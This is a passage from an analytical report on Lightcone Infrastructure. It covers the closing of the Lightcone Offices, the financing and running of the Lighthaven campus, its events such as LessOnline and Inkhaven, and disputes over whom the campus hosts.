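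Pace also had practical reasons. With the hotel under way, the team would have had to run two sites, and he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week at the offices to notice what was going wrong. An office was also hard to experiment with, because once people had desks, the team had mostly promised to leave them alone. He would have preferred to get to know MATS participants at a four-day workshop and invest in the best of them, rather than host everyone for two and a half months. His most serious criticism was that the offices had produced few new collaborations, except between people who already had a long history together.

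Money seems to have mattered less. Pace expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying. He personally wanted to leave because he thought the team could do something better, but says he would have kept supporting the people there in the meantime.

Habryka also acknowledged that his views might be rationalizations. He disliked how professional his surroundings had become, and he knew that people in that position often invent sophisticated reasons for preferring the old ways.

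### Replies from users and other readers

Several readers accepted that parts of the movement had done harm but couldn't see how an office had contributed. One pointed out that people there generally thought it was bad to speed up AI. Pace replied that someone clever and charming, but with terrible ethics, could gain good standing in the community, get a desk, recruit talented people who expect to do good, and then have them do something corrupt. Pace believed that if the offices had existed five years earlier, he would have let in Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. This supports the worry about admitting people based on their good standing, but it doesn't show how often an office would make such a difference.

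A community organiser from France asked why the team hadn't admitted better people. Pace replied that the offices were for the community, and he didn't think he had the right to decide alone who belonged to it. He compared himself to someone in a well-run branch of a company whose chief executive is stealing, because the branch's work still supports the rest of the company. The comparison only partly fits, because Lightcone could choose whom it served, and Pace wrote in the same discussion that he wanted to be far more selective in future.

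Another reader questioned whether the offices were worth the money. The reader assumed 30 full-time users who would each be a third less productive elsewhere, so that the offices added about 10 months of work every month. The reader put the cost at $185,000 a month, mistaking the yearly cost of staff time for a monthly one, and claimed that this would support 50 people in Europe who would otherwise do no such work. The correct monthly cost would support about 31. With the reader's other assumptions unchanged, the offices would have needed about 94 full-time users to add as much work as those 31 people.

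Lightcone replied that money offered to anyone willing to take it usually produces little. MATS participants had tried writing LessWrong posts, and only a few had written great ones. That is a reason to doubt that the 50 Europeans would do much good work, though the same doubt applies to a free office. The team conceded this, saying that free desks are only worth providing where good teams are already at work.

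One user who had worked in the offices almost from the beginning thought the main problem was who came and what they paid. This user wanted at least 60 to 70% of the people in such an office to be trying to understand how agents work, and very few to be working on strategy or recruiting, because those subjects are easy to talk about and had taken over the conversation. Another reader objected that such an office could lock in one style of research, and that somebody has to ask whether the technical work will reduce any risk.

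The same user suggested charging for desks, even at a heavily subsidised price. When desks are free, more people always want one than there is room for, so the hosts must keep turning people away and admission becomes a mark of status. If members can pay to bring guests, the hosts refuse fewer people. Lightcone came to agree. When a reader asked in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* why the team had gone on to build a campus, Habryka replied that the team charged for most things there, so people had less reason to flatter their hosts, and that it gave long-term space to only 10 to 20 people, including his own staff.

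One reader also asked what the closure would change, since the resident organisations had reportedly raised money for a new office from the same funders within weeks. If Habryka was right that the community was doing harm, his decision probably did little to slow it. The closure did free up staff time at Lightcone, which no longer had to decide who should get a desk.

### The offices that stayed open

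FAR AI opened FAR Labs, an office in downtown Berkeley, the same month the Lightcone Offices closed. About six months later, FAR Labs had roughly 30 members, mostly from four organisations, and wanted 40 to 50, according to FAR AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. FAR AI has since reported more than 40 members. Applicants must be working on AI safety or something related, such as advocacy or fundraising, and FAR Labs gives priority to organisations over individuals. Members' dues pay for daily operations, while grants pay for workshops and visitors. FAR Labs still offers visitors up to four weeks free and prices longer memberships to cover costs, including lunch and dinner, according to FAR AI's *Programs* page.

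Dues solve part of the problem that troubled Habryka. FAR Labs still has to choose its members, but whoever pays the dues also has to think each desk is worth the price. That is often a grantmaker, because many of these organisations depend on grants. Independent researchers without a grant are the most likely to be priced out, although they also have the fewest colleagues.

Constellation has grown much larger than the Lightcone Offices were. Constellation's *Site Operations Lead*, another job advertisement, describes five floors of an office building in downtown Berkeley. *Constellation Institute*, a profile on the jobs board The Impact Job, says that more than 200 people use the workspace each week. Constellation's chief executive, Nate Thomas, previously co-founded and ran Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. Constellation is an independent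 nonprofit. Its home page names no funders and lists no prices.

Constellation offers short visits and continuing access to "select individuals and teams", and many other people come through its programmes. These include the Astra Fellowship, which pairs new researchers with senior advisers and pays their costs; visiting fellowships of three to six months for full-time safety researchers; an incubator for new organisations; and, from the summer of 2026, a residency for generalists. This is similar to what Pace wanted in 2023, with many people passing through and a smaller group staying on. It does not ease Habryka's worry about inner circles, because exclusion is more noticeable at a place that advertises the quality of its guests.

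In 2022 MATS used the Lightcone Offices for free, and Lightcone furnished a second floor and hired another staff member while MATS participants were there. In the summer of 2023 MATS paid well over $100,000 to use part of the new campus for two months. It has since moved into its own space.

Mox opened across the bay in San Francisco. Manifold's *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025), a proposal sent to Open Philanthropy, praised the Berkeley venues but argued that San Francisco needed one because OpenAI, Anthropic and many investors are there. Mox says it has 150 members, including staff of both companies. It also gives a rare look at prices. On one price list, a four-person office costs $4,000 a month for groups working on causes Mox favours and $5,000 for everyone else. Prices on another page start at $3,200. That works out to $800 to $1,250 a month per desk, close to the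 $1,160 that Lightcone was spending on each person with access, although Lightcone's figure included free food and its members weren't all there every day.

### Does sitting together improve research?

The closest evidence comes from other sciences. In 2018 the economist Christian Catalini published a study of the Jussieu campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move. The labs had little control over their new neighbours, so Catalini could separate the effect of proximity from the tendency of friends to sit together. Labs that ended up in the same place became about 3.5 times as likely to do joint research, and most of the increase came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. They kept collaborating after a later move separated them.

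Proximity did not reliably improve the work, since neighbouring labs took on more weak projects as well as more strong ones. Their topics and reading also became more alike, while those of separated labs diverged. Habryka reported a related complaint in 2022, that several alignment researchers thought more clearly once they had left Berkeley, though he wasn't sure their work had improved. Still, in a field without an agreed method, researchers who gradually come to study the same things may miss a better approach, even if each of them gets more done.

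Pace observed that the offices produced few new collaborations, which seems to contradict the Paris result, possibly because alignment researchers in Berkeley already knew one another from LessWrong and parties, so there were fewer strangers to introduce. Eighteen months may also have been too short, or Pace may have underestimated how much collaboration happened when he wasn't present.

Another economist, Fabian Waldinger, studied what happened after the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities in 1933. Some departments lost excellent people while others lost nobody. His 2012 study found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who lost distinguished colleagues published no less than those who hadn't. But his earlier work found that doctoral students in mathematics departments that lost good professors did worse, both in their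 dissertations and in their later careers.

Together these findings suggest that an office helps newcomers most, which fits the MATS participant's account. But they are a loose guide to alignment research, because a professor in 1930s Germany was in a very different position from an independent researcher who may have no colleagues.

A short meeting can also help researchers start working together. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, published in 2017, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned scientists to 90-minute sessions where participants described their research to one another. Pairs who had been in the same session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than pairs who hadn't, though any given pair was still unlikely to do so. These scientists already worked for the same institution, so having offices near one another hadn't been enough to introduce them.

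The only evidence about the Berkeley offices themselves is testimony. On Constellation's home page, the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine says it is the only place where he has felt part of a brilliant team giving a meaningful project everything it had, and Jaime Sevilla, who runs the research group Epoch AI, praises its lunches. Constellation chose these quotations, so people who found the place distracting are unlikely to appear there. The closure of Lightcone's offices in March 2023 offered a small natural test, since some members soon had desks at FAR Labs and others presumably didn't. Nobody seems to have compared what the two groups produced afterward.

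## Buying, renovating and running Lighthaven

Lightcone bought the old hotel in November 2022, four months before closing the offices, and later opened it as Lighthaven. It is within walking distance of the University of California, Berkeley.

Habryka traces the plan to his team's yearly interviews with LessWrong's main contributors. Around 2020, people began to describe problems that new website features could not fix, he says in *The Deep Lore of LightHaven with Oliver Habryka TBC episode*, an interview for the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy. They wanted things such as better co-founders or somewhere to think hard about an idea with other people. Many people had left the Bay Area during the pandemic, and he saw a chance to design places for working together almost from scratch.

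In 2021 the team invited about 80 people to a ranch for what it called the Sanity and Survival Summit. Anyone who wanted to run a session had to write a memo of at least two pages. Everyone read it in silence for the first ten minutes, an idea Habryka got from a book about Amazon. At the end of the summit the team asked the guests whether it should build a campus. Habryka remembers 75 to 80% of them saying they would seriously consider moving to be near one. He admits that having just spent a year and a half mostly at home biased their answers.

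He liked the idea of Treasure Island, halfway between Berkeley and San Francisco, partly because visitors could arrive by boat. He also looked at the Presidio, a federal park in San Francisco where tenants can lease buildings but can't easily buy them. He settled on Berkeley because so many of the people he wanted were already there. One evening in March 2022 he and a colleague toured a 35,000-square-foot building downtown owned by a Buddhist college, whose director was open to sharing it. They admired the temple but didn't pursue the offer.

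### The Rose Garden Inn

The hotel they chose was an English Tudor mansion from 1903 with several neighbouring houses, according to Successful Meetings' *Rose Garden Inn*, a listing for event planners. 1st Berkeley Hotels' *Rose Garden Inn*, a tourist page, listed five buildings, including two landmark mansions. Marvin (1978) photographed one of the houses, whose pillars look like stone blocks but are concrete. By the pandemic the inn had become run-down. Habryka says rooms went for as little as $70 a night, although a guest found a notice in one room giving the official rate as $500.

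The property broker JLL put the inn on the market in 2021. Its brochure, *Rose Garden Inn*, advertised 40 rooms on about three-quarters of an acre, with permission to build 17 more, and said that no new hotel had opened in Berkeley since 2000. Lightcone instead turned bedrooms into offices and meeting rooms. When Lightcone Infrastructure announced on the EA Forum that the campus was open for bookings, it listed 24 bedrooms on the site and four more rooms that could hold either beds or small meetings. Another house a block away had ten bedrooms. Lightcone usually gives the size of the campus as 30,000 square feet, though its Manifund page says 35,000.

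### The loan and the owner

The hotel cost $16.5 million. Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company owned by Jaan Tallinn, lent $20 million, which covered the price and left $3.5 million for repairs. Habryka gave these figures in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte Ltd and how are they related*, after a LessWrong user found the lender in county records and asked about it. Commercial banks rarely lend even the full price of a hotel, especially to a charity, so Tallinn took a risk that few ordinary lenders would have accepted.

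According to the complaint in the FTX estate's later lawsuit, the sale to Lightcone Rose Garden LLC closed on or about 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. PacerMonitor's copy of the court's case record, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. and CFAR as separate defendants.

CFAR reported the property and the debt on its tax returns for 2022 to 2024, as US charities normally do when they own property through a company they control. By 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure had replaced CFAR at the top of the ownership chain, with Lighthaven LLC below it. Lighthaven LLC may be the old company with a new name.

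When people asked whether the FTX lawsuit endangered the campus, Habryka described the ownership differently, saying that a company of Tallinn's owned 100% of the equity and that the details were "a bit messy". Equity normally means what an owner would have left after paying the debts on a property. Critics who read the court papers concluded that Tallinn's company was the lender and Lightcone was the owner.

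The documents support the critics. In its complaint, the estate says the property is subject to a deed of trust and an assignment of rents in favour of Slimrock. A deed of trust is California's usual form of mortgage, and it gives a lender the right to have the property sold if the borrower doesn't pay. Slimrock would have little need for one if it already owned the whole hotel. The estate wrote the complaint to win money from Lightcone, so its account is partisan, but the loan isn't in dispute. The county recorder also lists the assignment of rents, and Habryka has confirmed the loan.

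Habryka's answer makes more sense as a description of who would get the money, since taken literally it names the wrong owner. If the campus is worth $20 million or less, Slimrock's claim covers its entire value, and the FTX estate could have gained nothing by seizing it.

### What the renovation cost

Habryka has said the renovations cost $7 million to $8 million in total. By his breakdown, $3.5 million came from Tallinn's loan and about $3 million came mostly from grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. Another $1.2 million went on a property next door, which Lightcone owns without a mortgage. These add up to $7.7 million, so his total seems to include that purchase, and the work on the hotel itself probably cost about $6.5 million.

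That was higher than about 85% of the costs he had considered possible before the work started, because the builders found much more water damage and mould than he had expected. By late 2024 the campus had also lost about $1.5 million on its operations.

A reader asked whether Lighthaven was still cheaper than the old offices once these early costs were counted. Habryka valued the renovated campus at $20 million and estimated that the offices would have cost $2 million over the same period. He concluded that Lightcone was about $2.5 million worse off. His arithmetic can be reconstructed in millions of dollars:

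16.5 (hotel) + 7.7 (renovation and the property next door) + 1.5 (losses) = 25.7 spent

25.7 − 20 (campus) − 1.2 (property next door) − 2 (offices) = 2.5

The estimate for the offices looks fair. At $116,000 a month, keeping them open for the 20 months from their closure to late 2024 would have cost $2.3 million.

The answer depends much more on the $20 million, which Habryka chose because it was the loan amount. He thought most buyers would pay about $15 million, since they would turn the place back into a hotel and throw away most of the improvements. At that price Lightcone would be $7.5 million worse off. He preferred $20 million because Lighthaven had shown that the site could earn money as a conference venue, so someone else might want it for weddings or company events.

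The University of California's investment arm paid $175.8 million for a 331-room hotel in downtown Berkeley, or about $531,100 a room, according to SFYIMBY's *University of California Purchases Hotel at 2121 Center Street in Downtown Berkeley*. That was about a fifth less than the hotel's 2023 appraisal. At the same price per room, the old 40-room inn would be worth $21.2 million, and Lighthaven, with the 28 rooms that can now hold beds, would be worth $14.9 million. These figures are close to Habryka's two estimates, though a large chain hotel is a poor comparison for a group of century-old houses with a garden. A buyer who wanted a hotel would also have to pay to restore the missing bedrooms.

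Habryka thinks that, in hindsight, Lighthaven would have been worth building even if FTX had never existed. He also thinks nobody would have funded such a risky project without the optimism that FTX's money created. He sees it as a bet that turned out well but could have gone much worse.

### A layout meant for conversation

Habryka took the main idea for the layout from the ranch where he held the 2021 summit. The ranch had five buildings around a large field, and guests tended to sit on the porches or on couches in the middle. Two people on a porch were too far from the others to be overheard, but anyone could look across the field and see where they were. He calls this "privacy with mutual visibility".

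He thinks ordinary conference venues force people to choose between privacy and being easy to find. A small booth is private, but it hides the people inside, so guests have to message one another to arrange meetings. In a crowded hall everyone is easy to find, but it is difficult to have a quiet conversation.

Distance also gives people time to decide whether to let someone join them. When a guest walks towards a pair on a porch, the pair notice from 10 or 15 metres away and either turn to face the guest or stay as they are. Habryka says that he would see how they responded and walk past about 60% of the time, without interrupting them or making them refuse him aloud.

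The podcast's hosts wondered whether a method that relies on reading body language suits rationalists, who aren't known for that skill. Habryka said he hadn't run into the problem. But the team had opened the summit by acting out several ways to respond to someone who asks to join, including letting them listen without speaking for the first 20 minutes. It had also tried to keep sessions to nine or ten people, because most people in a large audience aren't talking. So the ranch worked partly because the team taught its guests how to use it, and a group that rents Lighthaven for a weekend may not do the same.

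Lighthaven is smaller than a ranch but laid out similarly, with houses around gardens and an outdoor bar. Mowshowitz, who admires the place, says its many nooks and paths follow the principles of Christopher Alexander, an architect who wrote about the small features that make places comfortable to use. The team leaves whiteboard markers, sticky notes and other supplies all over the campus, which one organiser from the Centre for Effective Altruism particularly liked.

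The testimonials in Lightcone's announcement praise the campus's looks and its helpful staff. One visitor to Manifest, a conference about forecasting, compared it to a very good house party "crossed with Disneyland" and was still hearing about rooms they had missed, which is pleasant at a party but suggests that guests can't see everything at once. Lightcone chose the testimonials, and nobody seems to have compared how many conversations start at Lighthaven and at an ordinary hotel.

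A reader on the EA Forum asked whether the campus was morally any different from Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that an effective altruist charity had drawn much criticism for buying as a conference venue. Another replied that Lightcone had been open about its plans from early on, and that the abbey would have been received much better if its buyers had done the same. A venue can also be sold later, so the full price isn't money spent. That is a fair defence of the purchase price but not of the renovation, which a buyer might tear out.

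### The accounts for 2025

Conference organisers pay roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, and party hosts $25 to $75. Lightcone charges less for projects it considers good for the world, and sometimes nothing. It charges others more if their next-best venue would be expensive. A team member checked a year's calendar and found that outside groups or Lightcone's own programmes had filled 41 of the 52 weekends. With few weekends left to fill, he expected most new income to come from higher prices and richer customers.

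In late 2024 Lightcone expected the campus to almost break even the following year. Cleaners and porters were the largest running cost, at $320,000, which one reader said would let an entire family retire where he came from. Habryka answered that this paid for nearly all the service staff of a 100-bed conference centre. The plan also set aside $300,000 for property tax, $240,000 for operations and sales, $200,000 for repairs and maintenance, and $180,000 each for utilities, supplies and a rented building nearby. Lightcone's figures for the year itself were higher on both sides:

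| Millions of dollars | Plan for 2025 | Reported for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interest on the loan | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revenue | 2.55 | 3.2 |
| Result | −0.05 | −0.4 |

Lighthaven earned $650,000 more than planned, but its running costs were $1 million higher than planned, so the deficit was eight times as large as Lightcone had predicted. Some of the difference in costs may arise because the plan left out the core staff, who may be included in the reported costs.

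The interest is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million a year. Without it, the campus would have made $600,000 instead of losing $400,000. Lightcone had also put off the previous year's payment, so it paid Tallinn's company $2 million in 2025. The postponed payment is why Lightcone's appeal for 2025, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, asked for about $3 million when the normal shortfall was $1.9 million. Donors covered $3.1 million of Lightcone's spending that year, including $1.4 million for the campus's deficit and the postponed interest.

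### Property tax, MATS and 2026

Lightcone pays about $300,000 a year in property tax and has applied for an exemption. It filed in late 2024 and expects a decision to take two or three years. If the county grants the exemption, it will refund the tax Lightcone paid while it waited. Habryka says the campus would then have "basically" broken even in 2025, though by his own rounded figures it would still have lost about $100,000.

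The exemption isn't certain, because California gives it for property that charities use exclusively for charitable purposes, and Lighthaven also rents space to many kinds of paying customers. A donor probably shouldn't count on a refund.

Losing MATS could matter more. MATS paid about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of the revenue, and occupied the campus for five months before moving to its own space. It paid $240,000 a month, while the remaining $2 million averages about $286,000 for each of the other seven months. This supports Habryka's claim that MATS paid less per day than almost any other customer. If Lightcone could fill the five empty months at the higher rate, it would earn about $230,000 more a year than before.

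Finding those customers takes time, however. Habryka had been hoping for a large increase in revenue in 2026 and cut his forecast to between $100,000 and $200,000 because of the move. By June 2026 the forecast for the year had risen to $3.5 million, but bookings for the autumn were sparse. This table shows several possible results, assuming that costs stay at their 2025 level:

| Case | Revenue ($m) | Costs ($m) | Result ($m) |
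|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 as reported | 3.2 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| 2025 without property tax | 3.2 | 3.3 | −0.1 |
| Nobody replaces MATS | 2.0 | 3.6 | −1.6 |
| Others replace half of what MATS paid | 2.6 | 3.6 | −1.0 |
| Forecast for 2026 | 3.5 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| Forecast without property tax | 3.5 | 3.3 | +0.2 |

An empty campus would need fewer cleaners and less food, so the two worst results are somewhat too pessimistic.

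A more hopeful calculation, posted on LessWrong in June 2026, put the operating profit for 2025 at about $850,000 and concluded that the 2026 forecast would produce enough profit to pay the full $1 million of interest. A critic elsewhere correctly pointed out that the $850,000 seems to leave out about $250,000 of property tax, since Lightcone's accounts imply a profit of only $600,000 before interest.

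The same critic doubted that 8% more revenue could bring 18% more profit. That objection is weaker. Revenue would have to rise by $250,000 and profit by $150,000, so Lightcone would need to keep 60 cents of each extra dollar. A venue can often do that, because its tax, rent and most of its maintenance cost the same whether or not anyone is staying there. But Lightcone didn't in 2025, when, compared with the plan, its costs seem to have risen faster than its revenue.

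### If Lightcone couldn't pay

Critics have also argued about the loan's terms. One thought the $1 million a year was repayment of an interest-free $20 million loan, which would be cleared in 20 years. But Lightcone records it as interest in its accounts, and the June 2026 analysis describes an interest-only mortgage. This second reading is more likely to be correct, and it means Lightcone would pay $20 million over 20 years and still owe the full $20 million.

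If Lightcone stopped paying, Slimrock could ask the trustee named in the deed to sell the campus, usually without going to court. Until the sale, the assignment of rents would let Slimrock collect the campus's income. Slimrock would be paid first from the proceeds, and Lightcone would receive something only if the price exceeded what it owed. If the campus sold for $15 million, Slimrock would lose $5 million of its $20 million loan, plus fees and any unpaid interest. California law generally prevents a lender who forecloses this way from pursuing the borrower for the shortfall.

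Some critics therefore say that donors pay Tallinn's company every year, and that it gets the renovated building if they stop. They're right that the company would end up with the campus, but by Habryka's own estimates it would be lucky to get all its money back. Tallinn has also shown little sign of wanting the property, since he let Lightcone pay a year's interest late and is the main donor to the fund that gives it grants. The greater risk is that Lightcone depends on him as both a lender and a donor. If he became less willing or able to help, Lightcone could lose a large part of its grants just as its debt became harder to postpone.

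Lightcone could also choose to sell Lighthaven, and Habryka told donors at the end of 2025 that he would begin doing so if they gave less than the minimum Lightcone needed to survive. Slimrock would have to be repaid then too. The property next door, worth about $1 million, is a small reserve. If Lightcone had raised only the minimum, it planned to mortgage that property, which would have cost about $70,000 a year in interest and another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income from the campus.

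Mowshowitz would like donors to go further and pay off the main loan, then buy some of the surrounding buildings, since neighbours in Berkeley can cause a lot of trouble. A $20 million gift would save $1 million a year, a return of 5%. It would have turned the campus's deficit into a $600,000 surplus in 2025, enough to pay for about a third of LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects.

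## What happens at Lighthaven and disputes over whom it hosts

Outside organisations put on almost all of Lighthaven's events in 2025, while Lightcone supplied the buildings and some help with running them. Lighthaven has conference space for 140 people indoors and 500 outdoors, and about 80 can sleep there. Its customers have included the Progress Conference, for people who study what makes societies richer and more capable; Eleos ConCon, a meeting about whether AI systems could be conscious; and SPARC, which teaches reasoning to talented high-school students.

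Lightcone publishes a calendar of public events but no totals by type. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, the team says it ran "35+ programs and large events" at the campus "last year", with many thousands of attendees. It wrote this late in 2025, so it may mean 2024 or the previous twelve months. The rest has to be pieced together:

| Use | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone's own events | 2 (LessOnline, Inkhaven) | 3 (LessOnline, two Inkhavens) |
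| Research programmes | MATS, for five months | MATS has its own space |
| Outside conferences | Most of the calendar, including Manifest | Manifest and others; no total |
| Retreats and other private events | "A small number" | No total |
| All programmes and large events | 35 or more, if the count covers 2025 | No total |

Lightcone's own residencies have filled some of the time that MATS left free. A few writers and researchers also live or work at Lighthaven for longer periods. Habryka once hoped to turn this into a successor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, but he now thinks that was the wrong way to describe what he wants.

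### LessOnline and Manifest

LessOnline began as a companion to Manifest. Manifold, whose website lets people bet on future events, held the first Manifest at Lighthaven in 2023 and asked to return the next year. Lightcone decided to hold LessOnline the weekend before and to fill the days between with a loosely organised Summer Camp. It invited writers from the blogs that LessWrong grew out of, including economists and science writers who had since gone their own ways.

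The organisers wanted 200 to 400 people to feel as if they were at a retreat for 60. Conferences often use an app that fills the day with half-hour meetings. The organisers found this ruthlessly efficient and instead gave guests a shared document, where people wrote down questions on their minds and others added their names if they wanted to talk. They also provided childcare.

The 2024 festival barely broke even. In 2025 more than 600 people came, and Lightcone made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 with about half as much work from its core staff. The 360 people who filled in the feedback form gave the festival an average of 8.5 out of 10 and the venue 9.1. The net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who would enthusiastically recommend an event minus the percentage who wouldn't, was 37. If the roughly 40% of guests who didn't answer would have given the festival an average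 of 7, the average for all guests would be 7.9, which is still good.

An attendee who blogs as nomagicpill found it easy to approach strangers in 2025, because many people with prestigious jobs didn't mention them until half an hour into the conversation. The blogger made no lasting friends but was almost certain to return, and did. *LessOnline ticket sales are live* lists the dates as 5 to 7 June 2026 and the full price as $675, 35% more than in 2024. Lightcone doesn't seem to have published attendance for 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the higher price kept anyone away. Three days after LessOnline, Scott Alexander held a free meetup at Lighthaven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Berkeley Meetup This Wednesday* welcomed anyone, "regardless of whether you're very weird, very normie, or somewhere in between".

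### Inkhaven

*The Inkhaven Residency* announced a programme in which about 30 people would each publish 30 posts during November 2025. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern and Alexander would advise them. The announcement quoted Alexander as saying that people who blog every day almost always get somewhere. This supports the programme less than it seems to, because people who blog daily without being required to are already unusually keen.

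In the end 41 people came to Inkhaven. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, and 11 of the 20 posts with the most karma. About 5.2% of their posts reached the top 20, compared with 1.7% of the other 536, so an Inkhaven post was about three times as likely to get there. Habryka put the ratio at about two, probably by comparing the residents' 55% of the top 20 with their 28% of all posts. That would compare them with the whole site, including their own posts, instead of with everyone else. Their average karma was also higher, 50 compared with 27.8.

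Luck is an unlikely explanation. If residents' posts had been no better or worse than other people's, they would have had five or six posts in the top 20, and the chance of 11 or more would have been about 1%. But the figures don't show that Inkhaven improved anyone's writing, because the residents weren't typical LessWrong users to begin with. In *Inkhaven* (2025), a resident recalls an organiser calling an earlier essay the writer's "admission ticket". An index of mentions of the residency on Alexander's blog, also titled *Inkhaven*, shows that a winner of his 2025 review contest was going too.

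The residents could also choose which of their posts to put on LessWrong. If all 41 published every day, they wrote 1,230 posts that month, and only about a sixth appeared on LessWrong. They presumably picked the ones that suited the site and left the rest on their own blogs. An ordinary user who wrote two posts that month had far fewer to choose from.

A resident from the second Inkhaven, in April 2026, is a small example of the problem. *Inkhaven the 548th metapost* describes how the writer arrived late at night after missing a connecting flight and started a post early the next morning. That post became the writer's most upvoted on LessWrong, and the writer jokes, "I guess I clearly haven't improved since then." The residency may have given the writer time and a deadline, but it had hardly had a chance to teach anything. Comparing each resident's karma before and after the month would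 be a better test, and comparing residents with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be better still.

Residents thought Inkhaven helped them. *A statistical analysis of Inkhaven* reports mostly strong results from a survey of residents, but weaker ones for coming up with ideas and articulating them. One resident explained that they had arrived with plenty of ideas and had come to write them up. Respondents wanted more pressure to do almost everything, including getting their drafts reviewed. Someone at the second Inkhaven had already improved more than they had hoped but wanted a day off each week, partly so that people with technical work could do research.

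The first Inkhaven cost Lightcone about $50,000 overall, or roughly $1,200 per resident. Most of this was rent that Lightcone might otherwise have earned from other customers in November. Residents paid $2,000 to $4,000 each, about half of them with financial help, and sponsors gave about $75,000. In *Going Back* (2026), a writer who took part in the first Inkhaven and returned for a week of the second found the newcomers "louder and a bit less rationalist" and complained that there were too many posts about Inkhaven. Lightcone scheduled the third Inkhaven for 10 November to 11 December 2026.

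### The Guardian on Manifest's speakers

In June 2024 the Guardian reported that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to people linked to scientific racism, the claim that biology makes some races superior to others. The article drew heavily on Manifest, held there earlier that month. Its speakers included the political writer Richard Hanania. HuffPost had revealed in 2023 that he had written for far-right websites under a pseudonym years before, and he had disowned those articles. Alexander and the election forecaster Nate Silver were also on the programme.

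Manifold's organisers broadly replied that they had invited guests for other reasons, such as an interest in prediction markets, and that the people critics objected to were a small minority. One attendee who wrote about the weekend on the EA Forum thought the problem went beyond a few speakers. Both could be right. A handful of speakers among dozens is weak evidence of what most guests believe, but it can still put some people off coming, which makes the next year's guests more likely to be people who didn't mind.

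Manifold chose the speakers for Manifest, and Lightcone rented it the campus. But Lightcone had also arranged its own festival around Manifest that year, and by 2026 it was selling bundled tickets to the two events. Blaming Lightcone for every guest at Manifest would go too far, but because it advertised the conference to its own audience, it had some reason to care who spoke there.

At the Lightcone Offices, Pace had handled this problem by turning such people away himself. At Lighthaven, the team no longer makes most of these decisions, because each customer draws up its own guest list. Those customers may not share Lightcone's standards.

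### The event with Sam Altman

Mikhail Samin, who had donated to Lightcone, criticised it in 2025 for hosting an event where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke. Samin didn't name the event, but it was probably that October's Progress Conference, where the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Altman. Samin thinks companies like OpenAI are working on something that could destroy the world. In arguing against funding Lightcone, he also criticised Habryka's conduct and the cost of running LessWrong.

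Samin objected more to Habryka's answer when asked about the speech than to the speech itself. According to Samin, Habryka said Lightcone would be willing to rent Lighthaven to AI companies even for recruiting people to make AI more capable, perhaps at a higher price that would work as a tax. Some of Samin's friends, who had donated to keep the campus open because they thought it helped humanity survive, then regretted their donations. Lighthaven's website describes it as a place for events that "improve humanity's long-term trajectory". Samin compared it to a Marriott that had once hosted an effective altruism conference, which he might be glad existed but wouldn't donate to. On the EA Forum, another user replied that Altman was "far from the only problematic speaker" there.

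Habryka is willing to host AI companies at Lighthaven, although he closed the Lightcone Offices partly because he thought the people he was helping might be speeding up AI. He has also told donors that Lightcone takes a "relatively adversarial stance toward the labs". These positions are compatible because the offices were free, so Lightcone was paying to help whoever used them, whereas a company that rents Lighthaven would be paying Lightcone.

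To illustrate the tax with invented numbers, suppose an AI company would pay up to $100,000 for a weekend that costs Lightcone $40,000 to host. At a price of $70,000, each side gains $30,000. At $95,000, the company gains $5,000 and Lightcone gains $55,000, which it can spend on work the company might dislike. A high enough price therefore addresses much of the complaint that AI companies profit from a venue paid for by their opponents.

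It doesn't answer the complaint about recruiting. If the weekend helps the company hire engineers who make dangerous AI arrive sooner, the harm falls on everyone, and the company's bid won't reflect it. Habryka would have to believe that Lightcone does more good with $55,000 than those extra hires do harm. That might be true of a conference where Altman answers questions in front of an audience, since very few people will decide to join OpenAI because of it, but it is much harder to believe of a hiring event.

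Donors also covered the campus's $400,000 loss in 2025, which the price of a single event doesn't reflect. A customer who pays more than its event costs reduces that loss, so the Altman event may have saved donors money. But Samin's friends were objecting to a campus that had needed donations to stay open.

### Two ways to run the campus

If Lighthaven is a venue open to paying customers, Lightcone is responsible for safety, good service and a fair price, and event organisers are responsible for what their speakers say. This spares a small staff from judging every guest list and lets people who disagree about AI meet there. It also helps Lightcone's finances, especially now that MATS has left and there are more dates to fill. If Lightcone instead takes responsibility for whom it hosts, donors can trust that their money won't help people they consider dangerous. Lightcone would then have to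 turn down income and decide whom to refuse. It would need separate rules for speakers whose past articles it disapproves of and speakers whose companies it fears will build something dangerous.

Lightcone already judges its customers, since it charges less for projects it considers good for the world, but it seems more willing to raise prices for customers it distrusts than to refuse them. Banning AI companies as customers would not keep their employees off the campus. nomagicpill's *LessOnline 2026* describes employees of the leading AI companies having dinner with hedge fund founders and cinematographers at Lightcone's own festival. Banning these employees too would exclude people whom many attendees hope to persuade.

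The choice could also affect Lightcone's application for a property tax exemption, because a recruiting weekend is hard to present as charitable.

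## Grant-allocation software and public websites

Lightcone plays a supporting part in most of its software and design work, as it does at Lighthaven, where customers choose their own speakers. It writes software that divides up grant money, but other people judge the applicants. It also builds websites for reports that other people wrote. Outsiders may see that the result is good without knowing how much Lightcone contributed.

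### How the S-Process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wanted a grant-allocation method that favours projects at least one evaluator is excited about, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. Grants committees usually vote on each application or average their members' scores, and both methods tend to favour applicants that nobody strongly objects to.

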